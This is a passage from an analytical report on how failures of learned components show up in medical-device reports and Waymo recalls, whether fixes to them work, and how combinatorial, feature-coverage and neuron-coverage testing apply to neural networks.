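Adverse-event reports could fill some of the gaps, since they describe individual incidents and don't require a recall. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) examined 943 reports about AI-enabled devices submitted between 2010 and 2023, of which 594 concerned just two products.

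One product identifies microbes by comparing a sample with a library of known profiles. It sometimes named the wrong microbe, and many of these errors seem to have come from limits in the library. A microbe missing from the library is rather like a kind of patient missing from training data, but it isn't clear from the reports whether a learned component was responsible. The other product is a blood glucose monitor, which gave at least one user a wrong reading because the test strips had expired.

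The labels on the reports can also mislead. The database classed two reports about the glucose monitor as deaths, although neither report indicated that the monitor had caused the death. Another report described a false negative from a heart test, which the company traced to a human analyst. None of the 943 reports gave the location of the event, which is often important for a learned model because its accuracy can vary between hospitals.

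In *Artificial intelligence related safety issues associated with FDA medical device reports* (2024), Handley and colleagues read 429 reports to try to identify AI's role. They judged 108 to be potentially related to AI, but another 148, about a third, contained too little information for even expert readers to tell.

Medtronic's implantable heart monitors use deep learning to filter alerts, and at least 16 reports alleged that they had failed to recognise abnormal rhythms or pauses. *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026), a Reuters investigation carried by Tuoi Tre News, says that Medtronic reviewed the cases and concluded that its device had missed only one abnormal event. The company attributed some of the others to problems in displaying data, but declined to explain every incident fully. If Medtronic is right, several reports that looked like model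 failures were failures of conventional software or user misunderstandings.

Babic and colleagues point out that even a more detailed report about one patient may not show whether a device has failed. Suppose a device estimates that a patient has an 80% chance of having a disease, and the patient turns out to be healthy. The device may have worked correctly, since one in five such patients should be healthy. But if it gives the same estimate for each of 100 patients and only 30 have the disease, its estimates are clearly too high.

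The reporting system collects incidents one at a time, so it can miss a device that is wrong too often, even if doctors report every injury they notice. To find such a device, someone has to compare many predictions with what happened to the patients. This resembles Kästner's point that one wrong prediction is no reason to reject a model. Babic and colleagues propose that manufacturers report every three months on changes to training data, changes in where people use the device, and its performance.

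Conventional software can have the same problem. A conventional formula for estimating the risk of heart disease could give probabilities that are too high, and nobody could tell from one patient. But many learned components produce this kind of output, so more of their failures probably go unreported.

### A surgical device before and after AI

One way to work without the missing cause codes is to follow a product that gained AI after it went on sale. Surgeons use the TruDi Navigation System to guide instruments during sinus operations. In 2021, about three years after the device went on sale, Acclarent announced that its software would use machine learning. Acclarent says in court filings that it only distributed the system.

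Before the change, the FDA had received unconfirmed reports of seven malfunctions and one injury, or fewer than three reports a year. In the roughly four years afterwards, it received at least 100 reports of malfunctions and other adverse events, or about 25 a year. At least ten people were injured, according to the reports. In most of these reports, the system allegedly misinformed surgeons about where their instruments were inside a patient's head. Two patients who had strokes are suing and allege that the AI contributed to their injuries.

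The increase is large, but it is hard to tell how much of it came from AI. The Tuoi Tre News article doesn't give the number of operations for either period. If surgeons used the system nine times as often after 2021, reports could have risen as much without any change in safety. The FDA also sometimes receives several reports of one incident, and people may report more readily once they have heard of a problem.

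The learned component may not have performed the function that reportedly failed. Acclarent said the system used machine learning to identify parts of a patient's anatomy and calculate the shortest valid path between two points. The reports mostly concern the position of instruments, which a conventional tracking system could also get wrong. But if the software misidentified anatomy, a surgeon could misjudge where an instrument is. Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, says there is no credible evidence of a causal connection between the system or its AI and any injury.

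A better comparison would use the number of incidents per operation. Engineers would then run the old and new software on the recorded data from each incident. If only the new version gave the wrong position, they could investigate whether the trained model or some other change caused the error.

### A sepsis model that no recall recorded

Epic, whose software stores patient records in many US hospitals, also supplied a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested it in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*. They measured how often the model gave a patient who developed sepsis a higher score than a patient who did not. Guessing would achieve 0.5, and a perfect model would achieve 1. Epic had reported between 0.73 and 0.83, but the researchers found 0.63. At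 the alert threshold they studied, the model missed about two-thirds of the patients with sepsis.

A second study by Wong and other colleagues, covering 24 hospitals, found that the proportion of patients who set off alerts more than doubled in the weeks after the first Covid-19 admissions. Covid-19 can produce some of the same signs as sepsis, so the model had difficulty distinguishing the two. This looks like distribution shift, because the hospitals were using the same model on a different mix of patients.

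Neither problem led to a recall. Epic sold the model as part of its records software, and the FDA had not cleared it as a medical device, so it was absent from the lists of AI-enabled devices that recall researchers use. The regulation quoted in openFDA's *Device Recall Overview* also limits recalls to products that the FDA considers in violation of the law, and poor accuracy at a hospital does not automatically count as a violation. Each missed case could also look like an ordinary limitation of a model that nobody expected to be perfect, and the researchers found the problem only by comparing the model's scores with the outcomes of thousands of patients.

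In 2022 the news site STAT reported that Epic had overhauled the model and now recommended that hospitals train it on their own patients' data before using it. In 2024 the federal office for health information technology published a rule that, as Babic and colleagues describe it, would require predictive tools in certified health software to have "model cards", labels with information such as which patients the developers used for training and testing. A hospital could use a model card to see that its patients differ from the training group. But the hospital could not have learned from a card written before the pandemic that the alerts would double, so someone would still have had to monitor the model in use.

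## Whether a fix removes the failure

If nobody can locate the fault behind a learned component's failure, nobody can be sure an update has removed it. Repairs to learned components should then be less reliable than repairs to conventional software. An update can leave some of the original failure in place or break cases that used to work.

### Changes to conventional software

Repairs to conventional software go wrong too. The FDA analysed 3,140 medical device recalls from 1992 to 1998 and attributed 242 of them to software. In 192 of the 242 (79%), the maker had introduced the defect when changing the software after its first release.

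This seems to conflict with Wallace and Kuhn, who studied recalls from an overlapping period and classed only 6% of the faults as "change impact". But they sorted faults mainly by what was wrong with the program, while the FDA looked at when the fault was introduced. If a programmer adds a feature in version 2 and mishandles a value at the limit of its range, Wallace and Kuhn would probably call it a logic fault, and the FDA would count it among the faults caused by changes.

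The 79% does not show that an update is riskier than a first release, because a maker releases a product once and may then update it many times. Suppose the first release has a 5% chance of containing a fault that leads to a recall, and each of 20 later updates has a 1% chance of adding one. The updates would cause about 80% of the recalls, even though each is only a fifth as likely as the first release to introduce such a fault. The FDA's figure also combines updates that repaired something with updates that added features.

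Still, the figure means that conventional patches cannot be assumed safe. Companies dealt with most software recalls by issuing a patch or a new version, each of which could add a fault. The A320 software that Airbus withdrew in 2025 was itself an update, and the remedy was to go back to the previous version. A learned component can also be rolled back, since restoring a frozen network's old weights restores its old behaviour, including its old failures.

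### Waymo and the school buses

Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving taxi company, has publicly reported several software repairs. Its recall filings to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) give dates and some technical detail.

In US states such as Texas, drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), some of its cars stopped for a school bus but then drove on while children could still be crossing. The software already had features to keep the car from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted what other road users intended to do. After that, it sometimes treated a stopped car as blocking the bus and moved it off.

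This was a familiar kind of regression, in which a change to one part of the program disrupted another part that had worked until then. The new predictions could have caused it even if they were more accurate on average. Waymo did not say whether the prediction method was learned or whether programmers had written the rule about blocking buses.

The first event Waymo knows of happened on 22 September. Its engineers found the cause in October, and between 5 and 17 November the company updated all 3,067 affected cars so they would no longer prioritise getting out of the way over staying stopped. Waymo linked 12 traffic citations to the behaviour, the last on 14 November. It filed the recall on 10 December.

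Waymo's cars kept passing school buses after the company said it had updated the software. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* mentions five such incidents, which the Austin school district reported in November. Some of those cars may not have received the update yet, since it took 12 days to reach the whole fleet. The district asked Waymo to stop driving near schools at pick-up and drop-off times, and Waymo refused. A letter quoted by GovTech describes a car passing a bus while a student was still in the road, and concludes that the updates were "clearly not working as intended".

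NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of a later incident with a different immediate cause. On the morning of 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus that was picking up children. The car sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five human drivers also passed the bus. There was no crash, and NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause.

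This incident would have happened even if the November update had worked perfectly. The update concerned cars whose software determined that they were blocking a bus, whereas this car moved because a person gave it a wrong answer. But Waymo had designed its system so that one wrong answer could make a correctly stopped car move. A hazard analysis should cover that possibility, just as Uber's should have covered a distracted operator before the Tempe crash.

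### Did the school bus update work?

In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the remedy was adequate. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), a Reuters report, says the inquiry covers 2,895 cars and that most of the incidents happened after Waymo finished the update.

Even if most of the incidents came after the update, the repair may have worked, because the periods before and after it differ in length. The faulty release was in wide use for about two months before Waymo completed the update, and NHTSA could have collected later incidents for much longer. Suppose Waymo's cars passed 20 buses in those two months and 30 in the next six. Then 60% of the incidents would have come after the update, although the monthly rate had halved. The number of recorded incidents also depends on the size of the fleet and how many people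 are watching.

NHTSA has kept the total confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), so outsiders cannot calculate the real rates. The public counts also differ. The Austin district had documented 19 incidents by 24 November 2025, when the head of NHTSA's defects office emailed Waymo to ask about a fix (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Reuters still gave 19 a year later, which suggests that its figure leaves out the January incidents. NHTSA's own summary lists eight citations from Austin.

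Waymo says it has improved its cars' behaviour around school buses and has received no citations since March 2026. That is encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays, and a car is cited only if someone detects the violation. Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, points out that most reports come from Austin because its buses carry enforcement cameras.

Koopman, who has worked on the safety of self-driving cars for about 30 years, counts two failed fixes by Waymo and asks why anyone should believe its next announcement. By his rough estimate, Waymo's cars broke the school bus rules ten times as often as human drivers. Waymo said in December 2025 that its updated cars did better than humans. Both claims could be true if the update worked well, because Koopman was judging the cars' whole record, including the period before the update.

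He also suspects the technology, because he would expect end-to-end learning, in which training shapes the whole path from sensor data to driving decisions, to have trouble with rare situations that have special rules. For example, a stop sign on a bus means something different from one on a post. He does not claim that this caused the incidents, and the recall filing describes a different mistake, in which the car responded to the bus and then moved off.

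### Floods and closed freeways

Waymo's next recall, of 3,791 cars, concerned flooded roads. On 20 April 2026 an empty car on a 40 mph road detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down, and kept going. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo describes an interim remedy that limits when and where its cars may drive, using weather controls and changes to their maps. Waymo was still developing a final remedy when it filed the recall.

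Closed freeway lanes have proved a harder problem. In the table below, the events up to June come from NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). The later ones come from Rivers's *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026) and Wilkins's *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| 11 and 19 April | Six cars drive past ramp closure signs into construction zones in Phoenix |
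| From 20 April | Waymo restricts freeway driving until it has improved how its cars respond to closures |
| 18 May | Seven cars drive between cones into lanes under construction near San Francisco |
| 19 May | Waymo restricts freeway driving again |
| 16 to 29 June | Waymo updates the software, and resumes freeway driving on 25 June |
| 1 October to 6 November | Eight more incidents in closed lanes |
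| 6 November | Waymo issues an interim update |
| 9 November | Three more cars enter closed lanes |
| Mid-November | California bans Waymo from its freeways, and Waymo stops using freeways nationwide |

The ban also followed an incident in which a Waymo car drove onto the shoulder to pass police who were deliberately slowing traffic. Waymo says none of the closed-lane incidents in the November recall caused a collision or an injury.

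Waymo tried three remedies, and cars entered closed lanes after each of them. This is better evidence of a persistent failure than the school bus record, but it has limitations. The 13 entries Waymo listed for April and May happened on only three days. Cars running the same software tend to make the same mistake in the same conditions, so 13 entries need not mean 13 separate weaknesses. The June recall applied only to Waymo's fifth-generation system, while the November recall also includes the sixth generation. If some of the autumn incidents involved sixth-generation cars, they may be weak evidence about whether the June update worked.

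### What the filings reveal about cause

Waymo filed at least six recalls between May 2025 and November 2026. The earliest, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025), covered 1,212 cars with older software. The school bus, flood and June freeway recalls followed, and then two more on 19 November 2026. Press reports are unreliable for counting these recalls. For example, ABC7 Los Angeles' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis due to software glitch* (2026) linked its story about freeways to the flood filing, and had to correct a statement that Waymo was taking the cars off the road. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* cites a report that the November recalls covered 3,871 cars, but that was the figure for June, and Rivers gives 4,488 for November.

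Waymo left the field for the cause of the defect blank on NHTSA's form in its school bus, flood and June freeway filings. In May, it had restricted freeway driving until it could identify the root causes, but the field was still blank on 2 July, when Waymo amended the freeway filing to describe the finished update. Readers have to look for the cause in the rest of the text.

| Recall | Clue to the cause | Remedy |
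| --- | --- | --- |
| 25E-084, school buses | New predictions set off an existing feature for not blocking buses | Software update |
| 26E-026, floods | The car detected the water but did not stop | Limits on where and when cars drive, with a final remedy to follow |
| 26E-035, freeway construction | The car gave other hazards priority, failed to recognise the zone, or both | Software update and changes to operations |
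| 26E-086, closed freeway lanes | The car failed to recognise and avoid the closed lane | No freeway driving, with a final remedy to follow |

The other November recall concerned police officers directing traffic by hand. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) says the recall followed a collision in which a car obeyed an officer who was then briefly hidden from view. Waymo completed the update on 6 November, before it filed the recall.

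"Failed to recognise the zone" suggests a fault in perception, which is probably learned. "Gave other hazards priority" suggests a fault in planning, which could be learned, written by programmers, or a mixture. In the flood recall, the system seems to have detected the flooding correctly but responded wrongly. Maps may also have contributed to the failures in Phoenix, since the construction zones there were planned in advance and the June remedy included better ways of identifying such zones.

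Recurrence alone does not prove that a learned component was at fault, because a written rule that ranks hazards wrongly would also send cars into one construction zone after another. Repeated failures do make a single, easily located mistake less likely, because Waymo's engineers had strong reason to find it in June. To learn more, someone would have to replay the sensor recordings through each version of the software and check whether the car had registered the cones, which Waymo could do but the public cannot.

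### Better on average, worse on some cases

Laboratory comparisons of model versions avoid this problem, because the researchers know exactly what changed. Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2021), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, study "negative flips", pictures that an old image classifier gets right and its replacement gets wrong. These are regressions counted one picture at a time:

negative flip rate = (pictures the old version got right and the new one gets wrong) / (all test pictures)

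Suppose a company tests two versions of a pedestrian detector on the same 10,000 pictures.

| | New version right | New version wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Old version right | 8,800 | 200 |
| Old version wrong | 400 | 600 |

Accuracy rises from 90% to 92% because the new version fixes 400 errors and adds 200. These 200 regressions make up 2% of all cases (the negative flip rate) and a quarter of the new version's 800 errors. The two accuracy figures alone don't show that there were any regressions.

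Whether the new version is safer depends on which 200 pictures it now gets wrong. If they have nothing in common, the new version may be an improvement. If most of them show people in dark coats, the detector has a new and dangerous weakness.

Some regressions come from retraining itself. If a hospital replaced one of the two blood cell networks described earlier with the other, which differs only in its random seed, accuracy would stay the same but there would be about 50 regressions. The problem may shrink as models improve, since Lockfisch and colleagues found less disagreement between larger, more accurate networks.

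Yan and colleagues reduced negative flips, but did not eliminate them, by training the new model partly to imitate the old one, with extra weight on the examples the old one had classified correctly.

Teams that maintain conventional software often refuse to release an update if it fails any test that the previous version passed. Applying that rule to the 10,000 pictures would block almost every update, including ones that make the detector much better. A team could instead set a limit on the negative flip rate and list a few situations in which it accepts no regression. It would have to test those situations with new pictures each time, or the detector might end up handling the test pictures and little else.

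### Repairing a network directly

Retraining changes the whole network in order to correct part of its behaviour. Researchers have tried to make smaller changes, and a toy example shows why that is difficult. Suppose a detector gives each object a score based on its contrast with the background and its height, and treats anything that scores 0.5 or more as a pedestrian:

score = 0.6 × contrast + 0.4 × height

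A person in a dark coat has a contrast of 0.2 and a height of 0.9. The score is 0.12 + 0.36 = 0.48, so the detector misses them. Raising the weight on height from 0.4 to 0.43 raises the person's score to about 0.51, so the detector finds them. But a lamp post with a contrast of 0.25 and a height of 0.85, which used to score 0.49, now scores about 0.52, and the car brakes for it.

An engineer who knows about the lamp post can look for weights that get both objects right, such as 0.2 and 0.52, which give the person about 0.51 and the lamp post 0.49. Sotoudeh and Thakur (2021) automate this kind of search in *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks*. Their method turns the required answers into linear constraints and finds the smallest change to one layer that satisfies them all. For some kinds of network, it can also guarantee the answers across a whole region of inputs, not just at single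 points.

The guarantee shows that some repairs to a network can be verified, but it covers only the inputs that the engineer specified. Those could be most of the inputs that matter for a network like ACAS Xu, whose correct outputs engineers can write down. An engineer repairing a pedestrian detector can list the pictures in which it missed someone in a dark coat, but cannot define the set of all pictures of people in dark coats. The repair may not work for the next person in a dark coat, and it may change the detector's output on a picture of a lamp post that nobody listed.

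Recent work on language models gives a reason to test such repairs severely. Model editing changes a few of a model's parameters to correct a particular fact. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) found that editing methods succeeded about 38% of the time under realistic conditions, compared with about 97% in earlier reports, mainly because earlier tests gave the models parts of the correct answer. The methods also broke down after about 1,000 edits in a row. Correcting facts in a chatbot is very different from correcting a car's perception, but a safety team could also overestimate a repair if it tested it only on the cases that had prompted it.

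Engineers who cannot repair a component with confidence can restrict where it operates, as Waymo did for floods and freeways. A car barred from freeways will not enter a closed freeway lane, whatever caused the earlier entries, and testers can check the restriction like any other written rule. However, passengers lose the service where the restriction applies. When the company lifts the restriction, as Waymo did on 25 June, safety again depends on whether the update worked.

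## What triggers a failure and what testing can cover

A company that wants to lift a restriction first has to test its update, and how much testing it needs depends on what triggers the failure. A tester who tries every setting once will find a fault that a single condition triggers, but customers will probably be the first to encounter one that occurs only when 20 conditions coincide.

Most of the conventional faults that Wallace and Kuhn could judge were easy to trigger. They could count the triggering conditions for 109 faults, and only three of those needed more than two conditions at once. (They give the share of the others as 98%, but 106 out of 109 is 97%.) On one device, users could set the carbon dioxide alarm above its upper limit without a warning, so one test with a setting above the limit would have exposed the fault.

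An interaction fault causes a failure only when certain input conditions occur together. One ventilator, for example, could fail when its altitude setting was 0 metres and it was delivering less than 2.2 litres a minute. The most complex failure, in a pump, required four conditions: the patient had received a dose on demand, 31 days had passed, nobody had changed the pump's clock, and the battery was charged.

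Faults that need two conditions are cheap to look for. Wallace and Kuhn imagine a device with 20 inputs that each have 10 settings, which gives 10^20 combinations. At a million tests a second, trying them all would take about three million years. Pairwise testing only requires every pair of settings to occur together in at least one test:

pairs of inputs = 20 × 19 / 2 = 190

pairs of settings = 190 × 10 × 10 = 19,000

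Each test sets all 20 inputs and so covers 190 pairs. At least 100 tests are therefore needed, and 180 are enough with a known method. These tests would catch a fault like the ventilator's if one of the chosen flow settings was below 2.2 litres a minute and the tester noticed the failure, but they could easily miss a fault like the pump's.

Kuhn later compared these recalls with failures in web servers, browsers, databases and other software, and reports in *Assured Autonomy through Combinatorial Methods* (2023) that none of the failures involved more than six factors. The server and browser faults tended to involve more factors than the medical ones, perhaps because heavy use had already exposed the simpler faults.

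Even with a limit of six, thorough testing is not always practical. On the 20-input device, any six inputs have a million combinations of settings, and each test covers only one of them, so covering them all would take at least a million tests. If the inputs were on/off switches, it would take at least 64.

### What counts as a factor

Kuhn asks whether the limit of six factors also holds for autonomous systems, and leaves the question open. One difficulty is deciding what counts as a factor. A ventilator has an altitude setting, so altitude is clearly a factor, but a camera image has no list of settings.

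Kuhn's talk lists two factors in a car's failure to recognise a white truck against a bright sky. NIST's *Autonomous Systems*, a web page from the US standards institute where Kuhn works, lists four for what seems to be the same crash, adding the truck's height and its angle relative to the car. Both counts are valid, and a limit of six factors means little if people can choose how finely to describe a failure.

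Testing alterations to an input one at a time can also miss failures that appear when they are combined. In *A Combinatorial Approach to Testing Deep Neural Network-based Autonomous Driving Systems*, Chandrasekaran, Lei and colleagues tested three networks that choose a steering angle from camera images. They altered the images in seven ways, such as blurring, brightening and rotating them, and kept only alterations that, on their own, changed each network's steering by no more than 2.5 degrees. They then combined these alterations so that every pair occurred together in at least one test. For one image this produced 121 tests. One network steered inconsistently in 29 of them and another in 95.

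These may not be interaction faults, because each test could apply up to seven alterations and the results don't show how many a failure needed. The effects may also have just added up. If brightening an image shifts the steering by two degrees and rotating it shifts the steering by another two, the total can exceed the tolerance without any interaction between the alterations. Chandrasekaran and colleagues also acknowledge that rotating or shifting an image may change the correct steering angle.

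Some evidence suggests that testing small combinations of settings is enough for whole driving functions. NIST quotes a study by Klück and colleagues in which tests covering every combination of three settings found all the types of fault under study. Random testing and a search for dangerous scenarios did not find them all in every experiment.

### Thousands of tiny changes

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a network get it wrong. Changes too small for a person to notice can be enough because the network adds up the effects of many of them.

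Suppose a classifier scores a small picture by multiplying each of its 3,072 colour values by a weight and adding the results. Each colour value is between 0 and 1, and each weight is either 0.01 or −0.01. An attacker can change each colour value by up to 8/255, or about 0.031.

effect of changing one value = 0.01 × 8/255 ≈ 0.0003

effect of changing all 3,072 in the worst direction = 3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255 ≈ 0.96

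A change of 0.96 in the score could easily reverse the classifier's answer. If the attacker chose the directions at random, most of the effects would cancel out, and the score would typically move by only about 0.02. A tester who added random noise to pictures would therefore be very unlikely to find the failure. Real networks are more complicated than this sum, but small changes can add up in a similar way.

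Developers can train networks to resist such attacks, with partial success. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) examines 186 entries for image classifiers trained this way. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures, the most robust model gets 93.6% of unaltered pictures right. Under a standard attack that may change each colour value by up to 8/255, it gets 75.3% right, so the attack overturns about a fifth of its correct answers. The 98 models tested under this attack average 53% accuracy. On ImageNet, where the attack may change each value by only half as much, the average is 47%.

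Training a model to resist altered pictures also lowers its accuracy on unaltered ones. The most robust CIFAR-10 model is 5.9 percentage points less accurate on unaltered pictures than the best model without this training. Bunzel points out that papers on robust models rarely report this comparison.

If every colour value counts as a factor, adversarial failures can involve thousands of factors, far more than any conventional failure in Kuhn's data. This is strong evidence that networks can fail under a different pattern of conditions. It is weaker evidence about accidental failures, because the changes that rain and dirt on a lens make to an image are not chosen to cause errors.

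### Close variants of the same question

Even when nobody is attacking it, a model can also fail on some inputs and succeed on very similar ones. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 language models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four that require the same skill and reasoning but differ in details such as names, order or layout.

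The top five models got 96% to 98% of the questions right on a single try. When a model had to answer all four variants correctly four times each, the average for these five fell to 86%.

A drop is unsurprising when one error in 16 answers counts as failure. Its size is more informative. Suppose a model always gets the same 96% of questions right and always fails the rest. If its failures came in whole families, it would still pass 96% of the families. If they were scattered at random, it would pass

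0.96^4 ≈ 85%

The actual results were much closer to random scattering. Each of the top 12 models passed a share of families only 2 to 8 percentage points higher than if its failures on the four variants were independent. In most families where one of these models made any error, it failed on just one variant and answered the other three correctly every time.

This is a problem for testers, who usually try one value from each range and assume that the program handles the rest of that range the same way. They can check that assumption for a pressure alarm by reading its code. But success on three variants was little guarantee that these models would succeed on the fourth.

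Some of the failures did follow a pattern, though. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same variant, so something about it was probably difficult, even though reviewers had checked that all four variants used the same logic. About 16% of the failed cases that Kelly and colleagues examined involved an object that was partly hidden or overlapping another, which is a condition a tester could put on a list.

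The exam probably makes the models look less reliable than they are on ordinary easy questions, because it includes only questions that some model had failed. People also made mistakes, with 90.8% of individual answers correct on the original question in each family. Variation from one try to the next accounts for roughly half of the shortfall across all 18 models. A frozen pedestrian detector would not vary in this way, but 73% of the wrong answers came from errors in visual perception, which is the only task the detector performs.

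### Coverage of scene features

Kuhn proposes measuring how well a set of tests covers the inputs themselves. For images, testers can measure coverage of scene features instead of individual pixels. The calculation below follows one of his examples but uses made-up scenes.

| Picture | Weather | Light | Coat | View of pedestrian |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Dry | Day | Light | Full |
| 2 | Dry | Night | Dark | Full |
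| 3 | Rain | Day | Light | Partly hidden |
| 4 | Dry | Night | Dark | Partly hidden |

Four features with two values each make 6 × 4 = 24 possible pairs. These pictures contain 19 of them, so pairwise coverage is 19/24, or 79%. The missing pairs include rain at night and a dark coat in daylight. Every dark coat here appears at night, so if the detector misses both people wearing one, the team can't tell whether the coat or the darkness caused the misses. The team can use the list of missing pairs to decide which pictures to collect next. SMIRK's developers likewise chose 25 scenes that covered every pair of conditions.

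The best-known test of this approach on images uses aerial pictures of California, some of which contain aircraft. Cody, Adams and Beling (2021), in *Empirically Measuring Transfer Distance for System Design and Operation*, trained a network to recognise aircraft in pictures of Southern California. It was nearly 98% accurate on new pictures from the south but only about 85% on pictures from the north. According to Kuhn, a network trained on pictures from the north showed no such drop on pictures from the south, although it had about half as many training pictures.

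In *Combinatorial Testing Metrics for Machine Learning*, Lanus, Freeman and colleagues (2021) offered an explanation based on coverage. They described each picture by 12 features and divided each feature's range into three parts. There are 66 pairs of features, and each pair has 9 possible combinations of these parts, for a total of 594.

| | Southern pictures | Northern pictures |
| --- | --- | --- |
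| Number of pictures | 21,151 | 10,849 |
| Share of possible pairs present | 83% | 93% |
| Share of their pairs absent from the other region | 2% | 12% |

The north therefore contained many pairs that were new to the southern network, while the south contained very few that were new to the northern network. A team could have calculated this before using either network in the other region. However, two regions are weak evidence, and they could differ in ways the 12 features do not capture.

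A more detailed experiment suggests that gaps in training coverage can explain some of a network's errors. Cody, Lanus and colleagues (2022), in *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, trained a network on upright handwritten digits and tested it on rotated ones. They described each digit by four features, such as whether it contained a closed loop. At a rotation of 30 degrees, the network correctly classified 76% of the digits whose pairs of feature values had all appeared in training, and 51% of the digits with at least one pair that had not.

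Unfamiliar pairs were clearly a warning sign, but only 375 of the 10,000 rotated digits contained one. The errors divide roughly as follows:

errors on digits with an unfamiliar pair = 375 × 0.49 ≈ 180

errors on digits with only familiar pairs = 9,625 × 0.24 ≈ 2,300

More than 90% of the errors were therefore on digits that the coverage measure treated as familiar. Larger combinations or better features might have caught more of them. The choice of features mattered, because the link between coverage and accuracy disappeared when the researchers left out a feature that depended on rotation.

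Later work on aircraft images also found that some gaps in training data matter more than others. In *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (Lanus, Lee and Freeman, 2024), excluding certain landscapes or times of day from training had a statistically significant effect on detection, but excluding certain camera angles did not. A single coverage percentage gives all these gaps equal weight.

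Feature coverage is a good way to find gaps that people can describe, but it gives much less assurance about failures that depend on something nobody thought to include as a feature.

### Running every branch

Engineers can measure structural coverage, the share of the code that their tests have run, in several ways. Statement coverage measures how many of the statements have run, and branch coverage measures how many of the possible outcomes of each decision have occurred. Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), which DO-178C requires for its most critical software, also measures whether the tests have shown that each condition can change a decision by itself.

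Suppose an alarm should sound if the pressure is high and the pump is running. Three tests achieve MC/DC:

| Pressure high? | Pump running? | Alarm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Yes | Yes | Sounds |
| No | Yes | Silent |
| Yes | No | Silent |

Only the pressure differs between the top two rows, so the pressure must have changed the result. Only the pump differs between the top and bottom rows, so it must have changed the result there. If the programmer had typed "or" instead of "and", the alarm would have sounded in all three tests.

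A neural network makes few such decisions in its code. It mostly multiplies inputs by weights and adds the results, and nearly all of that code runs for every input. A tiny network shows what coverage can miss. It compares two sensor readings, x1 and x2, and should sound an alarm if they differ by more than 1, similar to the sensor warning on the 737 MAX.

h1 = max(0, x1 − x2)

h2 = max(0, x2 − x1)

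sound the alarm if h1 + h2 > 1

Suppose training produces a faulty version that multiplies h2 by 0.2 before adding it.

| Readings (x1, x2) | h1 | h2 | Correct network | Faulty network |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (3, 0) | 3 | 0 | 3, alarm | 3, alarm |
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0, silent | 0, silent |
| (0, 0.5) | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5, silent | 0.1, silent |
| (0, 3) | 0 | 3 | 3, alarm | 0.6, silent |

The tests in the top three rows exercise every branch. Each "max" produces both zero and a positive number, and the alarm both sounds and stays silent. Since every decision has only one condition, the tests also achieve MC/DC. Both networks pass all three tests, but with readings of (0, 3), the faulty one fails to sound the alarm.

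Conventional software can have this weakness too. If a programmer wrote the same alarm by hand and typed 0.2 instead of 1, the three tests would miss the mistake. Mistakes of this kind are familiar from recalled medical devices.

A tester would find either mistake by starting from the written requirement, "Sound the alarm if the sensors differ by more than 1." They would try a large difference in each direction, which leads to (0, 3). The tester doesn't need to know whether a programmer or a training algorithm chose the constant.

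The methods differ more for a pedestrian detector, because no requirement covers each case in this way. When no test reaches a branch in conventional software, the tester can ask which requirement the branch serves and whether a test is missing. The tester gets no such clue from a detector's code, because even one picture exercises nearly all of it. Structural coverage can help check the software that runs the network, but it gives almost no information about what the network has learned.

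### Neuron coverage

Researchers tried to fill this gap by counting neurons, the small units of calculation in a network, instead of branches. Neuron coverage is the share of neurons whose output exceeds a chosen threshold in at least one test. They developed this idea and more elaborate versions of it in the tools DeepXplore, DeepGauge and DeepCT between 2017 and 2019.

The top three tests reach 100% neuron coverage of the faulty alarm network but miss the fault. With a threshold of 0.2, they activate both of the network's neurons, since h1 reaches 3 and h2 reaches 0.5.

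An ordinary input can also produce high coverage. Chandrasekaran and colleagues measured coverage for one of their steering networks, which had 18,899 neurons. Most of the 19 original road images activated about 10% of them, but one image of a nearly straight road activated 73%. The altered images raised coverage substantially, in some cases activating more than ten times as many additional neurons in one part of the network as the original image had. The researchers left the question of whether higher coverage helps find faults to future work.

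In initial experiments with natural inputs, Li and colleagues (2019) found no correlation between a test set's structural coverage of a network and the number of inputs the network got wrong. They also argued that most of the combinations that coverage measures try to cover correspond to adversarial inputs, which would rarely occur in ordinary use.

Cody and colleagues say their results with rotated digits refute the claim that coverage and errors are unrelated. But they measured coverage of input features, whereas Li and colleagues criticised coverage measured inside the network. The digit results support choosing tests by input features but do not show that activating more neurons exposes more errors. NIST also doubts that neuron coverage is significantly related to safety, and compares it to statement coverage, a poor measure of how thoroughly testers have checked conventional software.

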